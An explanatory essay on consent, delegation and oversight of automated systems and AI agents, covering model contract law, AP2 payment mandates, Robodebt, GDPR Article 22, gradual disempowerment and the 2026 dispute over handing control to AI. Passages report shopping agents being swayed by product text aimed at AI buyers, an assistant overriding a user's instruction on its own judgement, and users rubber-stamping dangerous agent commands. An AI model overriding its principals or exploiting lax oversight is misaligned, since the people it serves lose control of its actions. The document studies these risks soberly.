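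The guide to the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) takes the same approach. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted the model law in 2024 as a template for national legislation. Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Under Article 7, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The guide describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality.

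Treating software as a tool can leave the user with less protection than a human agent would, even though the word "tool" suggests that she stays in charge. If Karim exceeds his instructions while acting for Ines, she can usually refuse the deal, provided she did nothing to make the dealer think he had more authority. If her software orders the wrong thing, she is in roughly the same position as someone whose fax machine sent the wrong order.

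The Model Law has an optional exception in Article 8, which could apply if the assistant misread Ines's request for 4 litres of paint and ordered 400. The shop cannot rely on the order if she could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. An order for 400 litres from a private customer might alert the shop, but an order for 8 litres would not, so she would probably have to pay for it.

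The European Law Institute, an independent organisation that drafts model laws, has proposed rules for digital assistants that would protect consumers further. The rules bind nobody unless legislators or companies adopt them. The institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises two that bear directly on consent. Article 6 would require suppliers to let the consumer either confirm a decision or object to it, or opt out of both. Confirming and objecting correspond to levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale of automation. Article 22 would limit the consumer's responsibility when an assistant does something one could not reasonably expect.

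At the same event, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University questioned whether this was fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably, and asked whether the rules might burden suppliers enough to discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission welcomed the legal certainty but thought some provisions might go too far.

In the paint example, the shop did nothing wrong if the order looked normal, and Ines may have done nothing wrong either. Only the assistant's supplier could have fixed the fault for all its customers, so it makes sense for the supplier to bear the cost in the end, even if Ines has to pay the shop first. The UNCITRAL Model Law leaves any claim against the supplier to other laws. The two organisations are now working together on standard contract terms. The project is scheduled to run until March 2027, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Model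 Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

### Signing a mandate for a payment agent

Payment companies need to know whether a customer authorised a purchase that software made. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses signed mandates to address this, and has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure login. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that payments made by software break the usual assumption that the user is present when authorising them.

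One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a request for two concert tickets, close to the main stage and costing no more than 1,000 dollars, as soon as they go on sale. If Ines made this request, the purchase would work roughly as follows:

1. The shopping agent repeats back what it thinks she wants it to buy.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows her the conditions. She confirms them, perhaps with a fingerprint. This creates two "open" mandates, one for what the agent may buy and one for how it may pay.
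3. When the tickets go on sale, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs it.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that particular cart and presents them along with the open ones.
5. The merchant and the payment firms check the cart against her conditions, then accept or reject it. A merchant who is unsure what she wants can also bring her back to confirm.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* ties the open mandates to one agent's cryptographic key and recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows. The agent may present another cart only if it receives a receipt showing that the first attempt failed, which should stop it from buying two sets of tickets.

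This is a careful way to approve a class of actions, and it makes the scope clearer than most human instructions do. But some conditions are much easier for software to check than others. The documentation defines checks for permitted merchants and items. In one example, the user will accept either red or blue shoes, plus a pair of socks, so a cart with both pairs of shoes fails. "Close to the main stage" is harder to check, unless someone turns it into a list of seats. If the agent buys seats in row 30 and Ines doesn't think that is close, all the signatures will still be valid.

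In one version of the scheme, the company that provides the agent signs in the user's place after getting their approval, and other firms accept the signature because they trust the company. This may be convenient, but it makes the record less useful to Ines in a dispute with that company.

AP2 provides evidence for disputes but leaves the procedure for settling them to others. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, reports that Mastercard launched virtual cards for agents in September 2026. Cardholders can limit how much an agent spends and at which shops, or require their approval for each purchase. Mastercard told Fortune that the usual card protections would apply and that its record of users' instructions could help in disputes. It did not specify who would be responsible if an agent bought something outside those instructions.

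Few shoppers seem ready to give this kind of consent. Sataua reports that 7% of fashion shoppers surveyed in Britain and the United States said they would let an AI assistant buy things without approval under conditions set in advance. ACI Worldwide, a payments company with an interest in the market, commissioned the survey. People might also feel differently about routine purchases such as detergent.

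### When an agent should ask

However carefully Ines writes her conditions, the agent will sometimes be unsure what she wants. It could ask every time, but each question costs her some time and attention. A simple rule is to ask when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that she would disagree with the agent's choice, L is what she would lose if it went ahead anyway, and c is the cost of interrupting her. Say the agent is about to book a non-refundable holiday. There is a 5% chance that she would reject it, and she would then lose 2,000 euros. The expected loss is 100 euros, so an interruption that costs her 5 euros is worth it. With that much at stake, the agent should ask whenever the chance of disagreement is above 0.25%.

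The loss from a bad booking depends on whether she can undo it. If she could cancel the holiday the next day for 40 euros, the expected loss would be only 2 euros, and the agent could book it and tell her afterwards. Asking is also worth less if she might not notice the problem. If she would catch a bad booking only half the time, asking her about the non-refundable holiday would save her 50 euros on average, still much more than the cost of asking.

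An agent can go wrong by applying the rule to one decision at a time. Suppose the shop runs out of Ines's coffee every week, and each time there is a 20% chance that she would dislike the substitute enough to waste 3 euros. The expected loss is 60 cents, which is less than the 5 euros assigned to asking her, so the agent never asks. Over a year, the expected losses add up to about 31 euros, when a single question could have settled the matter.

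Another difficulty is that the agent has to estimate p itself. If it has badly misunderstood what kind of holiday Ines likes, it may put the chance of disagreement at 0.1%, calculate an expected loss of only 2 euros, and book the holiday without asking.

Some decisions belong to Ines even if the agent is almost certain what she would say, such as whether to have an operation or how to vote. Asking her respects her right to make them, whether or not it prevents a loss. The rule also leaves out losses to other people. If the agent sells her grandmother's ring for a fair price of 300 euros, L may be close to zero in money, but she cannot get the ring back. Even when a price captures the loss, there is a reason to delay an irreversible choice, since she may learn something that changes her mind. A sensible agent would therefore keep a list of decisions it always brings to her and use the rule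 for the rest.

### Following instructions and guessing wishes

If Ines tells her assistant to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon, that flight may leave at five in the morning from an airport 90 kilometres away. She would probably rather pay 20 euros more. An assistant that follows her words exactly will sometimes do things she obviously doesn't want, but one that acts on what it thinks she wants may book a flight for 200 euros more because she complained about her back last week. Karim would face the same problem, and under the test of actual authority he should use both her words and what he knows about her.

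Medicine has developed this question further, because doctors often have to treat patients who can no longer speak for themselves. Under the standard of substituted judgment, a surrogate, usually a relative, tries to make the decision the patient would have made. If nobody knows enough about the patient to do this, doctors and relatives use the best interests standard, which means choosing what seems best for the patient. The two standards can lead to different decisions. For example, a devout patient might have refused a blood transfusion that doctors and relatives would choose under best interests.

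Relatives are mediocre at substituted judgment. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that asked patients what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and asked their surrogates to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

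This has led some bioethicists to suggest a patient preference predictor, a computer program that would estimate what a patient would want based on what similar people say they want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp et al., 2024) proposes training a language model on the patient's own writing and past choices. Such a model might draw on a great deal of information about a patient whose children live abroad. But it might also reflect how she presented herself to colleagues in emails, which tells us little about how she would want to die.

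The evidence so far is thin. *Incorporating Patient Values in Large Language Model Recommendations for Surrogate and Proxy Decisions* (Nolan et al., 2024) tested the related idea of giving a language model a description of a patient's values, using 50 invented patients. Experts gave the model's recommendations an average of 3.58 out of 5 for reflecting those values. Newer models would probably score higher, but no one can check whether an invented patient would have agreed. A better test would be to train predictors on people who can still speak for themselves, then compare the predictions with their answers.

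Even a very accurate predictor would not have the patient's consent unless she had agreed to its use. Some patients would rather have a daughter decide wrongly than a computer decide correctly, perhaps because they trust her or want her to have a say. Doctors use substituted judgment only because they can't ask the patient. Ines's assistant can usually text her, so it has less excuse for acting on a prediction when the decision is important.

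AI companies have to balance instructions against inferred wishes for all their users at once. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness the foundation, which means that models should serve what people value and treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of that.

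This is close to the idea of actual authority, since an instruction is strong evidence of what someone wants but not the only evidence. It handles the Lisbon flight well. The word "ordinarily" is risky, because a model that is confident about what Ines values could treat an instruction it disagrees with as poor evidence of what she wants. The emphasis on human agency and a requirement that models remain subject to human oversight both count against this. The document states what OpenAI wants its models to do, so it can't show how often they get the balance right.

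### Divided loyalty

OpenAI also sets firm limits on how its models serve users. Some limits are clearly desirable, since nobody should be able to get an assistant's help with a burglary. But they also mean that an assistant is controlled by its maker as well as its user, and a maker may want things unrelated to safety.

Suppose Ines asks for a good washing machine. One costs 480 euros, and another that is no better costs 520 euros and earns the assistant's maker a 30-euro commission. Karim would have to recommend the first or tell her about the commission. The assistant owes her no such duty, because the law treats it as a tool. Its maker may have duties under its contract with her or under consumer law, but the maker doesn't become her agent just because she uses its software. Article 12 of the European Law Institute's model rules deals with such conflicts of interest, and Article 15 would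 require suppliers to warn users about traders the suppliers know to be a problem.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) tested shopping agents in a mock online shop, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The agents were less likely to buy products marked as sponsored, but more likely to buy those the platform endorsed. All the agents favoured products in the top row. Small changes to a product's description, aimed at AI buyers, could also greatly increase its share of sales.

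So a company that ran both the shop and the agent could influence purchases by endorsing the products that earned it the most, without telling the agent to be disloyal. The experiment doesn't show that any company does this, since the agents had no commission to earn, but the incentive exists. Phil Bruno of ACI Worldwide told Sataua that companies that set the standards for agent shopping could keep the trade in their own systems "for decades to come".

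Disclosure would help Ines consent to a commission, as it would with Karim. It works less well when the assistant also does the buying, because she may never see the machine it passed over. She could pay for an assistant that takes no commissions. If she spends 3,000 euros a year through her present one, and commissions raise what she pays by 3%, they cost her 90 euros, so she would be better off paying a 40-euro fee. To compare them, she would need to know how much the commissions change what the assistant buys. An independent tester could estimate this by giving it the same shopping list with the commissions switched on and off.

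## Decisions about people who did not choose the system

Ines can let an assistant choose her washing machine because she is the one who will live with it. Suppose she also owns a flat and asks the assistant to pick a tenant from 40 applicants. If it picks badly, she may lose some rent. But it also turns down 39 people who did not choose to use it. One of them may be rejected because the assistant confused her with a woman of the same name whose last landlord evicted her.

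Ines's consent can't cover these people, because she can only hand over powers she has. She owns the flat, so she may choose the tenant, or let a friend or a program choose for her. She has no right to turn people down because of their religion, so the assistant can't get that right from her. She can accept the assistant's mistakes, but only those that affect her.

The applicants wouldn't have consented to a rejection from Ines herself, either. Examiners fail students and employers turn people away without asking their permission, and society would hardly work if they had to ask. A lack of consent therefore doesn't make a decision wrong, but anyone defending the decision needs another justification.

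Ines could ask applicants for consent by adding a box to the form that says "I agree to automated screening." But valid consent usually requires an acceptable alternative, and someone with three weeks to find a home has none if the form for every flat she can afford has the same box.

### What can take the place of consent

The decision maker first needs legal authority. A landlord's authority comes from owning the flat, and a benefits agency's comes from legislation. A decision that goes beyond that authority is unlawful, however accurate the machine is.

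The person also needs reasons she can understand. A rejected tenant can do nothing with "your score was 540". If the reason is an eviction in Leipzig in 2021, she can reply that she has never lived in Leipzig. Someone with the power to change the result then has to consider her reply before Ines signs a lease with somebody else, because a later correction will help only with the next flat.

Finally, it helps if the person has an alternative, such as another landlord or an assessment by a human being. Alternatives can disappear without anyone intending it. If 30 landlords who used to judge applicants in their own ways all start buying scores from the same company, a false record that might have led one of them to reject an applicant may lead all 30 to reject her.

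| Affected person | Who chose the system | Can the person go elsewhere? | What the person needs most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | The landlord or letting agent | Usually, unless landlords share a scoring company | A quick way to correct false records |
| Job applicant | The employer | Usually, with the same exception | To know what counted against them |
| Patient waiting for a bed | The hospital | Rarely in an emergency | A doctor who can look again before the delay does harm |
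| Citizen claiming a benefit | The government | No | Clear legal authority, and an appeal that the agency obeys |

A patient may have consented to treatment, but that consent doesn't determine her place in the queue. Moving her up would move someone else down, and neither patient can consent for the other.

These safeguards take time and money. If Ines had to give each of the 39 rejected applicants a half-hour hearing, the hearings would take nearly 20 hours, and she might let the flat to a friend's nephew instead. Automation can also help the people it affects. An agency that already holds someone's tax records could pay them a benefit they didn't know they qualified for. It makes sense to require more safeguards where a mistake would do more damage, and a government that demands money from poor people should have to meet a high standard.

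### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in benefits and recover the money. Entitlement to these benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, which recipients had to report. The tax office's figures from employers covered longer periods, so the system assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight, a method known as income averaging.

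Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the settlement of a class action, describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The system took the tax office's income figure and spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period.
2. It compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.
3. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, it sent the person a letter asking them to confirm or update their income by a deadline.
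4. If the person didn't supply enough evidence, it assumed that the averaged figure was right and sent a demand for the difference.
5. If the person didn't pay, the government could take money from their tax refund or bank account. It also used private debt collectors.

An invented example with simplified rules shows how this could produce a false debt. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. Tom works in a warehouse for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, earns A$1,200 a fortnight and claims nothing. Then he loses his job. For the other 13 fortnights he correctly reports no income and receives the full A$500. His earnings for the year total A$15,600, an average of A$600 a fortnight.

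| Tom's 13 fortnights on benefits | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$250 |
| Benefit due in total | A$6,500 | A$3,250 |
| Benefit paid in total | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$3,250 |

Averaging would have given the right answer if Tom had earned the same amount all year. People on benefits often don't have steady earnings, since many do casual work or are between jobs. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the official inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

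Tom could clear his name if he still had his payslips. The scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, and Murphy notes that people often had great difficulty finding documents from years earlier.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Other counts are higher. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, and the class action had about 648,000 members, including some whose debts officials had calculated from payslips and bank statements. Some of the 433,000 had probably been overpaid, but averaging alone couldn't show which of them, or how much they owed.

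By the end of May 2017, a tribunal that reviews official decisions had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 cases. The government did not appeal to a court, but it kept using averaging. In November 2019, in a test case called *Amato*, it agreed that a debt based on averaging was invalid. It promised refunds in 2020, and under the settlement it also paid A$112 million, including legal costs.

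Justice Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". He thought it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful. Many people told the court about hardship, anxiety and the shame of being treated as cheats. One mother said her son had taken his own life after the government demanded repayment of a debt she says he did not owe.

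A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), then investigated how this had happened. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. The Commission concluded that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

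### Which faults came from automation

Faults that would have remained if clerks had done the same work by hand were faults of the policy, not of automation. A clerk who followed the same rule with a calculator would also have arrived at Tom's false debt of A$3,250. Clerks could also have made recipients prove that they owed nothing, and officials could have ignored the tribunal with or without computers. The false debts did not depend on a software bug, so a more accurate computer would have produced the same ones.

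Automation accounts for much of Robodebt's scale. Before it, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. Robodebt raised unlawful debts against nearly 100,000 people a year. An officer who called Tom would have learned within a minute that he had been out of work since January.

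The system also had to follow its coded rules until a person changed them, according to the Commission's finding reported in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. An officer who had seen the same mistake 50 times might have complained to a manager or quietly stopped making it.

Removing officers from the process was a policy decision, but automation made it feasible and cheap. Without computers, the scheme would still have been unlawful, but it would probably have harmed far fewer people before someone stopped it.

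The Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review, explanations in plain language and published rules that independent experts could examine. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit such systems. It did not recommend a ban. The member of parliament Kate Chaney complained in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) that the legal framework still did not exist in April 2026, although the government was introducing new automated tools in aged care and disability support.

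### Article 22, clause by clause

The European Union has a general rule, set out in the four paragraphs of Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

1. People have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cutting off a benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as another example.
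2. There are three exceptions. The decision may be necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, a law may authorise it and provide suitable safeguards, or the person may have given explicit consent.
3. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception has to provide safeguards. At a minimum, the person must be able to get a human being to intervene, to give their own point of view and to contest the decision.
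4. Even under an exception, the decision can't use sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin, unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Either way, there must be suitable safeguards.

The consent exception requires free consent from the person the decision is about, so a landlord's consent is irrelevant. According to the preamble, consent is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly if the other party is a public authority. The exception therefore works best for people who could easily have said no, and a job applicant who needs the work or a claimant who needs the benefit can rarely give the consent it requires.

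Under Article 22, a European government could still have set up a system like Robodebt by passing a law that allowed automated debt notices and contained safeguards. But it would have had to pass that law openly, and legislators might have asked what happens to people who work for half the year. Article 22 is also weaker than the moral right to a human decision that Susienka defends, because it allows automated decisions in many cases and then lets people challenge them.

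The word "solely" leaves obvious ways around the rule. A company can have an employee click "confirm" on each decision, or it can buy a score from another firm and claim that its own staff decide. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with the second method in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it only provided information while the bank made the decision.

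The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have got no explanation from either company, since SCHUFA could say that it didn't make the decision, and the bank couldn't explain a score that it hadn't calculated. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so organisations have to obey it even if nobody objects. It did not define "strongly". A letting agent who rejects everyone with a score below 600 clearly draws strongly on it, but the answer is less clear for an agent who also reads references and rejects nine out of ten low scorers.

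In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a person refused a contract because of an automated credit assessment is entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. It may be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. If the assessment company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

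Such an explanation would have been very useful to Tom. If the first letter had shown that the system assumed he earned A$600 every fortnight, he could have seen the mistake immediately. An explanation is less useful to someone who understands the rule but thinks it is unfair. A tenant may learn that she would have got the flat if she lived in a richer postcode, but she still needs somebody with the power to decide whether postcodes should count.

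The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions for most significant automated decisions, but it must tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. The stricter approach remains for decisions that use sensitive data. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, which should make it harder for an organisation to avoid the rules by having someone approve decisions without reviewing them.

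Supporters of this change can argue that the exceptions mostly gave people boxes to tick, and that the right to challenge a decision is what helps them. But under the old rule, a company had to justify its use of automation before anyone was harmed. The new rule relies more on people noticing a problem and having the energy to complain, and many people who received Robodebt letters did not notice a problem or lacked the energy to complain.

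The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. A lender could then automate loan decisions without showing that its staff were unable to handle them. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal before it can replace the existing wording.

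### When a whole society is affected

Article 22 deals with one decision about one person. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher asks what happens to a society that makes more and more of its public decisions this way. "Algocracy" is his word for government by algorithm. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. For public decisions to be legitimate, people must be able to take part in making them and to understand how they are made.
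2. Relying on algorithms reduces people's ability to do both.
3. So relying on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if the results are good.

The argument resembles an older one against rule by experts. Even if economists know more about tax than the rest of us, we can reasonably refuse to let them set our taxes without asking us. Danaher doubts that societies will resist algorithms, given how useful they are. He considers several ways to live with them, including human review and technology that would help people keep up, but is not confident that any would solve the problem.

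One reply is that few citizens understand how a central bank sets interest rates, yet most people accept its decisions. They rely on politicians and journalists to watch the bank, and parliament can change its powers. A government could similarly let specialists inspect an algorithm on the public's behalf. But Robodebt suggests that understanding is not enough. Its rule was simple enough to explain in a paragraph, and members of the tribunal understood it well enough to reject it 29 times, but they lacked the power to stop it.

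In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry that AI could remove one source of that power. People influence large institutions explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need them. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably content, and a company whose staff can leave has to listen to them. If AI does the work of all these people, institutions lose that reason to care what they want.

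People could lose influence through small steps that each seem sensible, without any AI system rebelling. Companies that replace staff with AI grow faster than those that don't. They can then spend some of their profits lobbying for laws that suit them, while AI produces more of the news and entertainment that shape people's opinions. People might still vote but be less and less able to make the result count. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.

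One objection is that political power doesn't depend only on work. Pensioners in most rich countries do little paid work, yet they have a lot of political influence. But they live among workers who expect to grow old and whose parents are often pensioners. Nobody knows how well voting rights would survive if almost the whole population depended on payments from the state. Another objection is that if everyone had a capable and loyal AI system, it could warn them about the danger and help them organise against it. This might work if the systems really were loyal and ordinary people's systems were not far weaker than those of large companies.

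Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, offers some evidence about how quickly AI is displacing people. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he criticised the view, which he thinks is common in the AI industry, that machines will inevitably take over from people. He argued that anyone who held this view five or ten years ago, if told what AI could do today, would have predicted far more unemployment and loss of human power than we see.

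Ball was not answering Kulveit and colleagues directly, and they set no date in their argument. Slow progress so far is mildly reassuring because it leaves time to react, but the incentives they describe could still take effect later. Ball accepts that he could be wrong, and that societies might have to abandon many basic principles of liberalism if companies run by AI began to outcompete human ones.

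### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give authority to such systems, and in many cases should. Their reasoning resembles Moor's example of passengers and automated cars. They think that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, refusing it control may be irrational or even unethical.

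Mills linked this view to earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026, Amodei said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps based on human values. But he also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

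Rivals took the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should not trade self-determination for efficiency or security. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

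His main complaint was that the report confused AI governing society, which he opposes, with AI completing a task from beginning to end, which he thinks is often desirable. His examples of the second were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He would still consider slowing or stopping some uses of this kind, such as those that threaten severe job losses or let AI develop more powerful AI without enough human supervision.

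The distinction is useful for his own examples. A system that designs a cancer drug has no authority over anyone, because regulators still decide whether to approve the drug and patients decide whether to take it. But some tasks are part of governing. Robodebt automated the calculation of overpaid benefits from beginning to end, and that calculation was an exercise of state power over hundreds of thousands of people. Distributing an economy's resources would be a much larger case. Whether the people affected can refuse or overturn the result therefore matters more than whether a system completes a whole task.

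Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they talk about human control while building much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. The accusation is somewhat persuasive, although every company in the dispute has something to sell, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before.

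Outside the companies, people disagree about what Amodei really thinks. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), considers the Axios framing uncharitable, since people already let AI make some decisions, and finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Connor Williams, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), argues that it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover, given his writing and more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic.

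Mowshowitz's larger criticism applies to all the companies. He thinks most of their leaders know a handover would be deeply unwelcome but have no better plan for a world with superintelligent AI. Every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building it. If he is right, a chief executive can sincerely oppose a handover and still help bring one about.

### Whether a majority can consent for everyone

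Amodei's answer relies on democratic processes. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), Émile Torres objects that AI companies are already deploying dangerous technology without the people's consent. Even if a country held a referendum and 60% voted to let a superintelligent system run the government, it isn't obvious that this would count as consent for the other 40%.

Majorities routinely bind minorities. People who voted against a tax still have to pay it, and few of them think this makes the tax illegitimate. But they can campaign to repeal it, and in most democracies the courts protect some of their rights whatever the majority wants. The referendum would be a more extreme case of the same thing if the country could take its power back from the AI system. If it couldn't, the minority would lose the chance to reverse the decision, which is the main reason to accept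 defeat in a vote. Mill doubted that a person could sell himself into slavery, and the case for letting a majority permanently give up other people's freedom seems even weaker.

A national vote would also leave out most of the people affected. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so even a majority of all Americans would be only a little over 2% of humanity. Everyone else, like the tenants who applied for Ines's flat, would be subject to a system they did not choose.

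People not yet born can't vote. Every generation makes choices for later ones, by building cities, burning coal or writing constitutions, so their lack of consent can't rule out every lasting decision. Refusing to hand decisions over to a superintelligent system would also be a choice made for them. If the system would have cured a disease, the people who go on dying from it never agreed to the refusal either.

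Still, if people keep control now, their grandchildren can hand it over later, though they can't bring back anyone who died in the meantime. Giving up control for good would leave their grandchildren without a choice. Even voters who expect the system to govern well therefore have a strong reason to limit any grant of power, perhaps to ten years with a vote on renewal.

A time limit helps only if people can take back control. A country that let AI run its electricity grid would have to keep training engineers who could run it without AI. Otherwise, when the ten years were up, voters would have to choose between renewing the mandate and losing their electricity.

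## Whether human oversight works and who answers for the outcome

Systems smaller than a national electricity grid also need people who can step in when something goes wrong. Oversight is a person's ability to understand, check, stop or reverse what a system does. People who propose automating something risky usually promise that a human will check it, so safety depends heavily on how well people check.

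### Before, during and after

A person can oversee a system at three points. Suppose a hospital lets software choose and order drugs, and asks a pharmacist called Leila to oversee it.

Leila could approve each order before it takes effect, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation. A wrong order would then reach a patient only if she approved it. But each patient would have to wait for her to read the order, and at three minutes an order, 1,000 orders would take her 50 hours.

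She could instead monitor the system while it runs, with the power to stop it. This suits processes that are too fast or continuous to approve step by step, such as a pump that adjusts a drip every few seconds. It works only if she notices the problem in time and can stop the system safely. If the drip is keeping up a patient's blood pressure, switching off the pump could be more dangerous than leaving it on.

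Or she could review a sample of last week's orders. This comes too late for patients who have already taken the wrong drug, but she can spend an hour on a difficult case. She may also notice patterns that she couldn't see in a single order, such as doses that are consistently too low for very heavy patients.

Reviewing afterwards may be enough when the hospital can easily correct a mistake, and approval beforehand makes more sense when it can't. Most hospitals would want some of both. When Ines's assistant should ask her also depends on how easily a mistake can be corrected.

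### Why careful people miss mistakes

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of what goes wrong with human oversight. Engineers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, then rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. She pointed out that even a highly motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

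Operators also lose skill when they rarely do the task by hand, yet they have to take over when something unusual has happened and the task is hardest. If the computer uses more information than a person can take in, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little practice.

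Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this worse. Leila may not look for an allergy because the software hasn't flagged one. Or she may see a dose ten times the usual amount and assume the software has information about the patient that she doesn't. Both mistakes are understandable. If the software is right 98 times in 100, trusting it is usually sensible, but the hospital employs Leila to catch the two errors.

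Frequent requests for approval also wear people down. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, so they evidently can say no when they have something substantial to read.

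An experiment that Anthropic paid for gives more direct evidence. The 1,053 professional testers in it knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

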